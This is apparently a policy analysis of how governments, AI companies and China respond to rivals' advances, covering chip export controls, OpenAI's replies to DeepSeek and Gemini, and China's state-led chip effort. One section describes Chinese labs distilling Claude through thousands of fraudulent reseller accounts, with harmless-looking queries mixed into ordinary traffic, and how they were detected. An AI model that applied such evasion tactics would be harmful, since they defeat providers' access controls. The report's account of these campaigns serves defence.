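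The equipment rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), clearly grew out of the 2022 rule. In it, BIS answered 43 relevant comments on the earlier rule under 63 topics, including whether a paragraph on depositing metal should include the words "or tungsten". Officials could hardly have done that work in the seven weeks after the phone's release. The phone may have affected the final wording or made the rules harder to weaken, but 7 October 2022 is the better starting date for this package, which gives a lag of 375 days.

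### What answered the phone

The quickest specific reply was a set of letters that the Commerce Department sent in late 2023 to dozens of American suppliers of SMIC, as Alper and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters in *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. The letters suspended permission to sell to SMIC South, the unit that experts believed had made the chip. The 2022 rules had already banned such sales, but companies with older licences, which generally last four years, could continue. One of them, Entegris, legally shipped parts and materials to SMIC South until the letters arrived. A market researcher estimated that a sudden loss of all American supplies could interrupt production there for three to nine months, depending on stocks. The letters probably had a smaller effect, because many companies had already stopped selling to the plant.

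The letters could go out within four months because they changed existing permissions and needed no new rule. They closed a gap that had been open since October 2022. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the delay negligent.

On 7 May 2024, 252 days after the phone's launch, the department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell certain chips to Huawei. Both companies confirmed this in filings, according to Clarke's *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*. But BusinessWorld's *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* connects the move with a more recent product, Huawei's first AI laptop, released in April. If the laptop prompted the decision, the lag was at most 36 days. The revocation applied to chips that Huawei bought from American companies, so it did nothing to stop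 SMIC from making phone chips.

The largest reply came on 2 December 2024. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip working. BIS also added 140 entities to the Entity List. It gave 16 entities a stricter status that extends American control to many foreign-made tools. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* identifies SMIC subsidiaries and factories connected with Huawei among those 16. Some of the equipment controls were meant to make it harder to print a chip layer in several passes, the method SMIC had used for the phone chip. Companies had until 31 December, 490 days after the phone's launch, to comply with parts of the package.

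### How a rule is made

A new control starts with evidence about what the rival can do and which foreign goods it depends on. For the Mate 60 Pro, the foreign goods were harder to identify because a teardown reveals a chip's structure and materials but not which machines produced it. More than six months after the launch, Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that SMIC had used tools from ASML and two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

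BIS then has to describe the goods precisely enough for a customs officer or a company lawyer to recognize them. A supplier can change its product slightly and keep selling it if the definition is too narrow, but a definition that is too broad stops ordinary trade in equipment for car and appliance chips. GAO found that Commerce worked with six other agencies to develop and enforce the 2022 and 2023 rules, and any of those agencies may want changes to a draft.

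Negotiating with allies can take longer than drafting the rules. Many companies told BIS that controlling American equipment alone would fail because customers could buy from other countries. BIS replied that the danger was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinates export controls and decides by consensus. The United States acted first, in October 2022. Japan's controls took effect in late July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September. Dutch companies could complete deliveries under existing licences until 1 January 2024, 451 days after the American rule.

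BIS can publish a rule quickly once the text is ready. Most American agencies must propose a rule and take comments before it takes effect, but export-control law exempts BIS from this. It usually issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect while companies are still commenting. Most of the October 2023 equipment rule took effect on 17 November, after a 30-day delay.

After that, officials still have to decide on licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they must refuse unless there is a good reason not to, while "case by case" review leaves much more to their judgement. Other agencies also review applications and may attach conditions to a sale. In 2025 GAO found that BIS had removed or changed some of these conditions without consulting those agencies. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars in exports, so it relies heavily on companies to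 check their own customers.

### Stockpiles and loopholes

Tightening export controls in steps gives the targeted company time to stockpile. In May 2020, the United States restricted foreign production of chips that Huawei had designed, but Huawei could still buy other companies' chips. It did so until August, when a second rule ended most of those sales. CSIS estimates that Huawei built up about two years' supply.

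The effect of a stockpile is easy to calculate for something that a company uses up at a steady rate. Say it needs u units a month and learns D months in advance that a control is coming. If it buys b units a month until then, it has (b − u)D in store when the rule takes effect. The shortage begins

D + (b − u)D/u = D × b/u months

after the first news. With four months' notice and purchases at three times the normal rate, the company runs short after 12 months, not four. Cutting the notice to two months would bring the shortage forward by six.

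Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the United States was likely to restrict high-bandwidth memory, and large Chinese purchases had begun by early August, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The rule came about four months later. BIS knew about the danger of stockpiling and had tried to prevent it in 2022 by making its rules enforceable before the comment period ended. But early enforcement works only if a rule's contents stay secret during months of talks with other agencies, companies and allies.

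Stockpiled machines are a bigger problem because they can work for years. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose 72 per cent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan, whose export controls were only just starting. Spare parts eventually run out, but a company can stockpile those too.

SMIC also had time to buy equipment legally. The 2020 listing set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Hardly any equipment met that test, because more than 90 per cent of the machines for one generation can sometimes be reused for the next. Officials followed the wording and approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. Sales under those licences may have been lower. CSIS's industry sources said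 BIS refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021, more than two years before it suspended the older licences.

The 2022 controls depended on what a buyer would do with a machine, which was hard for sellers to verify. In *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, McCaul (2024) complained that only SMIC South faced a presumption of denial. According to research he cited from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, a covered bridge for moving wafers connected SMIC South to another SMIC plant, which could still get licences for the same equipment. SMIC also bought through shell companies, according to industry sources.

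McCaul called SMIC's progress a "smoking gun" for violations, but the phone alone does not prove them. SMIC was already producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, so it had nearly all the machines it needed for 7 nanometres, and much of the later improvement could have come from practice. One person in the industry told CSIS that illegal diversion of materials and parts was "rampant", while others denied that complete machines were being diverted. BIS responded to the risk in December 2024 by adding eight warning signs to its guidance, such as an older plant ordering equipment meant for advanced chips. CSIS found it disheartening that this had taken two years.

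### Revisions and reversals to December 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| January 2023 | BIS extends the controls to Macau |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits and covers more equipment and countries |
| April 2024 | BIS updates the October 2023 rules |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and 140 entities |
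| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and tells chip factories to check their customers more closely |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license H20 sales to China |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, and BIS moves to case-by-case review |
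| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Nearly every change tightened the controls until January 2025, but policy was less consistent over the next year. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. By late 2024 some researchers wanted the government to ban it too, because it was good at running AI models, even though it was poor value for training them. The Trump administration in effect stopped sales in April 2025, but reversed the decision about three months later. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

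These reversals were faster than most of the tightening. A president can often relax a control through licences, without defining new goods or persuading allies to follow. Officials can therefore spend a year closing a gap in the controls and see the benefit disappear in a few weeks. Nvidia argued that controls would help Chinese competitors take its place. The argument has some merit, but the company also had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

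BIS said in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Pillsbury, a law firm, warned exporters that they might still be at risk because violations have a five-year limitation period.

The formal repeal came with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Chinese companies could not legally import the best American chips, but they could rent computing from data centres abroad that had them. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed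 in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

The rule came 119 days after a White House official accused Moonshot, in July 2026, of using banned chips to build Kimi K3. But BIS had asked for public comments on cloud computing providers in its rules of 17 October 2023, 1,129 days before the later rule. Companies sell cloud computing openly, so nobody had to detect anything secret before acting.

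BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and it took effect three days later, which left little time for stockpiling. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. This central control may have shortened the debate between agencies, although no public record shows how long the drafting took. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the comment period closes on 19 January.

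The rule may have its own loopholes. Its limit applies to the combined computing of data centres that work together as a unit, so a customer that rented from several unconnected centres might stay under the limit in each. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies affected by the rule, suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

### Whether late controls still work

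The case that controls always trail is strong when the measure is SMIC's best chip. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, had said the controls would shut down advanced production at SMIC, but they did not. CSIS observed in December 2024 that the United States and its allies had updated the controls about once a year, while China's countermeasures were much faster. The first two major packages were 375 days apart, and the second and third were 412 days apart.

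SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but by late 2024 CSIS put the actual figure in the low tens of thousands. SMIC was also struggling to move to 5 nanometres. Its yield was about 50 per cent in 2023, compared with 76 per cent at TSMC in 2017, also without EUV machines. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it expected to sell only 30 million that year. Given time, a country can make a small number of good chips with stockpiled machines, but AI developers need very large numbers of them.

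Some of this shortfall might have occurred without controls, since 7-nanometre production is difficult and SMIC had less experience than TSMC. The best evidence that the controls had an effect is the blocked sale of EUV machines. ASML was ready to ship them when the Dutch government agreed to block the sale, so SMIC had none to stockpile and has been constrained ever since. Most later controls covered equipment that SMIC had already been buying for years.

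The chip controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He stood to gain from lifting the ban, but his complaint is hard to explain if the controls had no effect. Still, Chinese models were only months behind the American leaders in 2026. The controls may have kept that gap from closing, but nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips.

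The cumulative argument also has to account for what China gains from the pressure. By one academic estimate, Chinese firms' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022, though mostly for older generations of chips. State subsidies were growing before the controls, but the threat of losing American suppliers gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy local machines they would once have rejected. Before the United States restricted YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, in December 2022, the company had more than 800 staff working over three years to remove American technology from its supply chain. The restriction hit YMTC hard at first, but less than a year later it was reportedly preparing to restart advanced production.

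## AI companies as the first to respond

BIS issued its broadest reply to Huawei's phone 461 days after the launch. OpenAI's chief executive ordered a reply 13 days after Google released a strong new AI model in November 2025. Companies do have advantages in speed, but this comparison overstates them somewhat, because an order to staff is a much smaller step than a set of export controls.

An AI company can begin testing a rival's model on the day it comes out, by downloading the weights or paying for access. The company's chief executive can then reassign staff and computers with a memo. The company can also cut prices, raise usage limits or bring forward a release, and customers notice the same day. In a government, different people in different offices handle these steps.

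Training a better model still takes months. Large developers work on several models at once, so they often have one nearly ready when a rival makes an announcement. This makes them look faster than they are, because outsiders may mistake a planned release for a reply.

### The first eight weeks after DeepSeek-R1

R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone could use it for free. At the time, OpenAI offered its reasoning models only to paying customers.

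| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Action | Days after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | OpenAI | Promises free users its next reasoning model, o3-mini | 3 |
| 24 January | US Navy | Forbids its members to use DeepSeek | 4 |
| 26 January | OpenAI | Promises subscribers 100 o3-mini queries a day | 6 |
| 28 January | Pentagon | Begins blocking DeepSeek on its networks | 8 |
| 31 January | OpenAI | Releases o3-mini, with 150 queries a day for subscribers | 11 |
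| 31 January | NASA and Texas | Ban DeepSeek on government devices | 11 |
| 7 February | Two members of the House | Introduce a bill to ban it on federal devices | 18 |
| By 17 March | Commerce Department bureaus | Ban it on their own devices | 56 |

The early government dates come from Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog that described the pace as remarkable. The navy acted a week before OpenAI released anything, because banning its own members from using an app, like changing a usage limit, requires only an internal order. Some offices were still slow to issue one. The Commerce Department's bans became public only in March, according to *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025). These bans all protected government data, but they did not improve American AI or weaken DeepSeek's.

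OpenAI had already planned the release of o3-mini when DeepSeek released R1. In December 2024 it said the model would come out at the end of January, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*. investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025) cites a Wired report that the launch was ahead of schedule. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI moved the date by a few days, but the December announcement is the stronger evidence.

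The terms of access are more likely to have been new decisions. The dates of the two promises come from BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, and Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) gives the final limit of 150 queries, 50% more than OpenAI had promised five days earlier. Even here, the link to R1 is inferred from timing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more explicit about later products. BGR reported that he praised the new competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

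Altman also conceded that OpenAI would have a smaller lead and had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. But it took OpenAI until August 2025, more than six months after R1, to release its first open-weight language models since 2019.

AI companies could also respond by spending more. Altman wrote after R1 that computing power mattered more than ever, and OpenAI was in talks to raise $40 billion, about six times what it had raised the previous October. But OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project with a planned cost of $500 billion, the day after R1 came out, so they must have negotiated it beforehand. The spending boom therefore began before R1. R1 could have ended the boom by persuading investors that good models needed fewer chips, and the fall in Nvidia's share price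 on 27 January suggests that some of them briefly believed this.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and would delay other work, including advertising, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). The delayed projects also included autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9 per cent of the time, against 53.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

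Most of the work on GPT-5.2 came before the code red. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told reporters that the company had been building the model for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, so it must have existed before the memo. Simo said that the code red helped with the release but did not determine the date. The Verge's sources, cited in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025), said instead that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it up because of Gemini 3. If they were right, the code red brought the launch forward by a week or two at most.

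The 13 days are a more useful benchmark of company speed than the 23, because they measure how long a well-informed company took to decide and redirect its resources when no outsider could veto the decision.

Google's experience three years earlier shows that execution may not be as quick. It declared its own code red after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had money and staff, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT depends on, but it still took about a year to release the first Gemini model. Users then found serious errors in its products, including advice to eat glue in a search feature, and Google did not clearly regain the lead until Gemini 3.

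### Stopping distillation

A developer that wants to train on a competitor's answers needs a great many of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories did this with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. They bought access from resellers who ran thousands of fraudulent accounts and mixed the laboratories' questions with ordinary traffic. If Anthropic closed one account, the reseller opened another. Each question was harmless on its own, but they came in tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same skill. Anthropic identified the laboratories through network addresses, payment patterns and account data that matched their employees' public profiles.

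| Published in 2026 | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba, in one campaign | 151 million |

The June figure comes from a letter to two senators, which 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) describes. It covers 45 days and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day through some 25,000 accounts. The September figure appears in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Better detection may explain part of the increase, but closing accounts and publishing names evidently did not stop the practice.

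Anthropic reported a more effective defence on 12 October, 231 days after its first post. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99 per cent. A 90 per cent cut to the 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, almost as many as the three February campaigns had together. The company found the problem, told the public and closed accounts quickly, but it needed most of a year to find a defence that seems to work.

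The government took nearly as long to issue advice. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) came out on 8 September, 197 days after Anthropic's first post. The agencies accused six Chinese developers and advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic had announced its own versions of the first two measures in February and was already developing ways to make its answers less useful for training.

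Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, long after the first versions of both DeepSeek models came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the underlying accusation may be right even if the dates are wrong.

How much Chinese developers gained is also uncertain. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and Anthropic wrote that their progress depended on it "in significant part". But one cannot tell from a count of exchanges how good a model would have been without them, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the figures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

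The ethics are also disputed. Fortune (2026) asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to fake accounts, evasion of its ban on Chinese customers and breach of its terms of service. These are good reasons for a company to close an account, but a government would probably need more to justify sanctions.

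### Amazon's Ergo

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software and office work. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes it as a new option for businesses, with compromises in performance and licence terms. The launch came 11 days after the House chairs called for American alternatives to Chinese open models, but Amazon cannot have built Ergo in response to them. The company says it spent 11 months building the training infrastructure from scratch (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”*), so work must have begun by about January, half a year before Kimi K3. Amazon may have decided later to publish the weights, but says it did so because customers wanted control over their models.

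Whether Ergo beats Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese rival in Amazon's results, depends on who wrote the test. Ergo won all three of Amazon's internal tests, including one on software engineering by 65.4 to 58.6 per cent, but Kimi won eight of the nine public tests (Amazon, 2026). Amazon argues that its own tests are the most objective because it keeps the tasks out of training. That removes one source of error, but Amazon also chose the tasks from its own businesses, so Ergo may have an advantage on these tests that other customers would not see.

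On the software test, Ergo cost $1.41 a task and took about 14 minutes, while Kimi cost $1.58 and took 22. This makes Ergo a serious American competitor among cheap models that companies can run themselves. It was released nearly two years after R1.

### Where company and national interests part

Some American companies adopted Chinese models while American developers competed with them. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace.

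Both companies told the House committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models. Running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The committees called their cases illustrative, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts it reviewed. Three large users are too few to show how dependent the whole economy is, but their cases show why a sensible firm might choose a Chinese model, since it keeps the savings while most of any harm from national dependence falls on other people.

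The terms can also change after adoption. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that newer Chinese licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. Remler points out in Just Security that Kimi K3's licence requires this of companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue.

Cloud companies have an incentive to offer whatever their customers want. Microsoft announced that it would host R1 and said it had tested the model. Remler found no other large American provider that had publicly claimed to test a specific Chinese model. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, and it leaves that assessment to customers.

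Nvidia makes money from any country's models as long as they run on its chips. On 22 July 2026, the day after Bessent threatened sanctions, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped the government would not restrict Kimi or other Chinese models. 九派新闻's *黄仁勋反对美国限制中国AI模型* (2026) quotes him as saying that excellent open models should be used. Morales's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* (2026) reports that he also dismissed fears of backdoors. A week later he called open-weight models crucial to the industry, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) observed that cheaper models could leave more money for hardware.

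Huang's argument has merit despite his interest, because defenders can inspect an open model and run it without depending on a few large companies. But his confidence about security goes beyond the evidence. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This could be an accident of training, but the user gets flawed code either way.

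Developers may also exaggerate a rival's gains, as people accused Mulliner of doing in 1909, because those gains can help them argue for policies they want. In its March 2025 proposals for the US AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic used its first distillation findings to argue for export controls, a policy it already supported.

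This is evidence that companies have a motive to exaggerate, not that they have done so. CAISI broadly supported what Anthropic said about GLM-5.3, and Altman's admission of a smaller lead was unwelcome news for a company seeking $40 billion. Companies also have reasons to play down a rival. A developer might tell investors that the rival is behind and tell officials that it is dangerously close. The distillation argument allows the developer to make both claims because it attributes the rival's success to copying.

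### How company findings reach the government

Companies sometimes learn about a foreign model before any government tester could. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted, and it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. This kind of warning would be valuable to CAISI, which usually tests Chinese models after release.

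Officials learned much of what companies have reported about rivals because the companies chose to share it. Anthropic published its February findings, gave technical details to "relevant authorities" and wrote to the two senators in June. It has worked with OpenAI and Google on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September it published its tests of GLM-5.3, which the House chairs cited two months later without naming Anthropic.

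Companies that use Chinese models had less reason to volunteer information. The House committees began sending letters in April, according to the House Select Committee on China, and needed seven months of briefings and document requests to complete their report on three of these companies.

Officials can check some company claims more easily than others. CAISI could download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, but to verify an accusation of distillation, it would need the accuser's private records or evidence in the Chinese model. In July Bessent said officials had found the watermarks of American models in several Chinese ones, and promised an investigation within days or weeks. If the government published such evidence, outsiders would depend less on companies that compete with the accused.

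### Whether the government can direct a company's reply

The government can more easily forbid companies to do something than direct them to do it. By July 2026 its rules blocked direct Chinese access to a few frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. But OpenAI and Google could still legally sell other advanced services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and they confirmed to the Financial Times that they did. All three parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Anthropic chose not to sell to such customers. OpenAI and Google were selling to a group that Anthropic accused of copying its model on a huge scale, and all three American companies were following the rules.

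Officials can also use the government's buying power. A ban on DeepSeek in federal work could extend to contractors, as an earlier rule on Huawei equipment did. This might push many firms towards American models without a general ban, although it would not affect companies with no government business.

Government pressure on a domestic developer can backfire. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over how the military could use its models. *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reported critics' fears that restricting a leading American laboratory while foreign rivals advanced would widen the gap Washington wanted to avoid. The headline overstates the contrast, because the military had also banned DeepSeek from its own devices. Still, the government was in conflict with one of the companies it relied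 on for evidence about Chinese developers.

### Whether private speed makes up for state delay

The best argument for tolerating a slow government is that it can't make some of the replies itself. Only Anthropic could see who was copying Claude and cut them off. American developers kept the lead in the most capable models through 2025 and 2026 without waiting for government funding, and Amazon built an alternative to Kimi before Congress had agreed on how to promote one. An early official reply might also have been a mistake, since a ban on R1 in its first week would have rested on almost no published testing.

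A company responds to the threat a rival poses to its own business. Free access to o3-mini gave people a reason to stay with ChatGPT, but it did nothing to stop a criminal from using R1. The House chairs cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, 20 months after American companies began responding to DeepSeek. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

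Suppose a rival's model does 8 units of commercial harm and 2 units of security harm a month. Companies end the commercial harm after 1 month and the government ends the security harm after 12:

Total harm = 8 × 1 + 2 × 12 = 32 units

Security accounts for a fifth of the monthly harm but three-quarters of the total, because it lasts much longer. The total would fall only to 28 if companies replied twice as fast, but to 20 if the government did. If the companies' reply also halved the security harm after the second month, the total would be 8 + 2 + 11 = 21, nearly as low as with a government that replied twice as fast. Faster company replies can therefore make up for a slow government to the extent that they also improve security.

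AI companies' defences against distillation should slow the next Chinese model as well as protect sales, if the early figures hold. Giving defenders early access to a powerful model can help them fix software before attackers get a similar one.

Ergo is more ambiguous. It could reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it also gives anyone another capable model to download. On Amazon's software test, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's leading closed model only months earlier. Amazon's licence requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, which will matter to businesses such as banks and airlines but is unlikely to deter criminals.

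## Whether China mobilizes faster

China's leaders can direct state banks, companies and universities towards a technology goal without waiting for a legislature that might refuse. This whole-of-nation system should shorten the steps of deciding on a reply and funding it, where the United States often loses months. It helps less with the other steps. China did not reply especially quickly to two foreign AI gains, AlphaGo in 2016 and Claude Mythos in 2026.

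### How the system divides the work

The system is modelled on the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Communist Party leaders decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb, and China tested one in October 1964. From 1962 a committee under the premier, Zhou Enlai, could order any ministry to supply people and materials. The programme had one customer and did not need to make a profit, so it is an imperfect guide to industries whose products must sell.

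Party leaders still set the goal, usually in a five-year plan, and since 2023 a party commission for science and technology has coordinated the work. Ministries turn the goal into a list of technical problems. They can let laboratories and companies bid to solve a problem, or pay two teams to work on it and later drop the slower one. State funds buy shares in the companies, state banks lend to them, and provinces and cities add land, cheap electricity and their own money.

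*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) quotes the official slogan for this arrangement, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". According to Yu, officials also steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia's products. This gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers some guaranteed customers while their chips are still worse than Nvidia's.

Ministries send expert panels to test the work at agreed milestones, and a team that fails may lose its next payment. Party inspectors look for corruption. Local officials' promotion depends partly on meeting targets, so they have a strong reason to act quickly and also a reason to exaggerate their results.

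### The chip effort

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030 (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He thinks two waves of American controls made this long-term plan urgent: the early restrictions on Huawei and EUV machines, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023.

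The central government's main source of money is a series of investment funds, known together as the Big Fund.

| Fund | Set up | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The three funds total 687 billion yuan, about $95 billion at the May 2024 exchange rate. They invest in companies instead of giving them grants, and the third fund is planned to run for 15 years.

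In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that Beijing would give a few successful companies, including Huawei and SMIC, easier access to subsidies and more control over state-backed research. They would no longer have to meet certain performance targets first. The report came 165 days after the American controls of October 2022. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the US Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was receiving an estimated $30 billion in state funding, had bought at least two chip plants and was building three more. The association represents Huawei's competitors, so its estimate warrants some caution.

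In this arrangement, Huawei designs chips, SMIC makes many of them, and Chinese toolmakers try to replace the foreign machines. Chan describes Huawei as the coordinator of the whole network. The initiative deserves little credit for the processor in the Mate 60 Pro, because SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022.

Later results are more impressive. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. The US government caused part of this change by blocking Nvidia's best products. Low yields still limit China's output of advanced chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

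### What the system speeds up

When China's central leadership makes a goal a priority, it saves time because it doesn't have to persuade each ministry, bank and province that the goal matters. The national legislature votes on the budget every March and has never rejected one. A Chinese chip company can therefore plan around a 15-year fund, while a new Pentagon programme may have to wait for a continuing resolution to end.

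The difference is smaller in the time each country took to provide new funding. China's third chip fund came 595 days after the controls of October 2022. In the United States, members of Congress introduced a bill to subsidize chip factories in June 2020, and it became law about 790 days later, in August 2022. China was faster by more than six months, but its count starts from a rival's action, while the American count starts from the bill's introduction and leaves out any earlier delay.

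Chinese funding is not always steady, either. Bloomberg reported in January 2023, less than three months after the American controls, that Beijing had paused large chip investments because a wave of COVID-19 was straining its finances. The government was limited by its budget even though no legislature had objected.

The main advantage of China's political system may be persistence. Beijing has kept chips among its priorities since 2014, despite failures that an elected opposition could have attacked. This only partly fits the earlier finding about democracies. They may borrow more easily over a long rivalry, but they also change governments more often.

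### Where it loses time

Leaders cannot correct a failing programme until they learn about it. Suppose news of a failure has to pass through four levels of government, and each level has a 70 per cent chance of reporting it honestly to the next. The chance that the leaders hear is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24 per cent.

If they also send inspectors with an even chance of finding the failure on their own, the figure rises to 62 per cent. This is one reason Beijing relies so much on inspections. The worst example of filtered news is the Great Leap Forward. Officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million, and the state took grain from villages that had none to spare. Tens of millions of people died in the famine.

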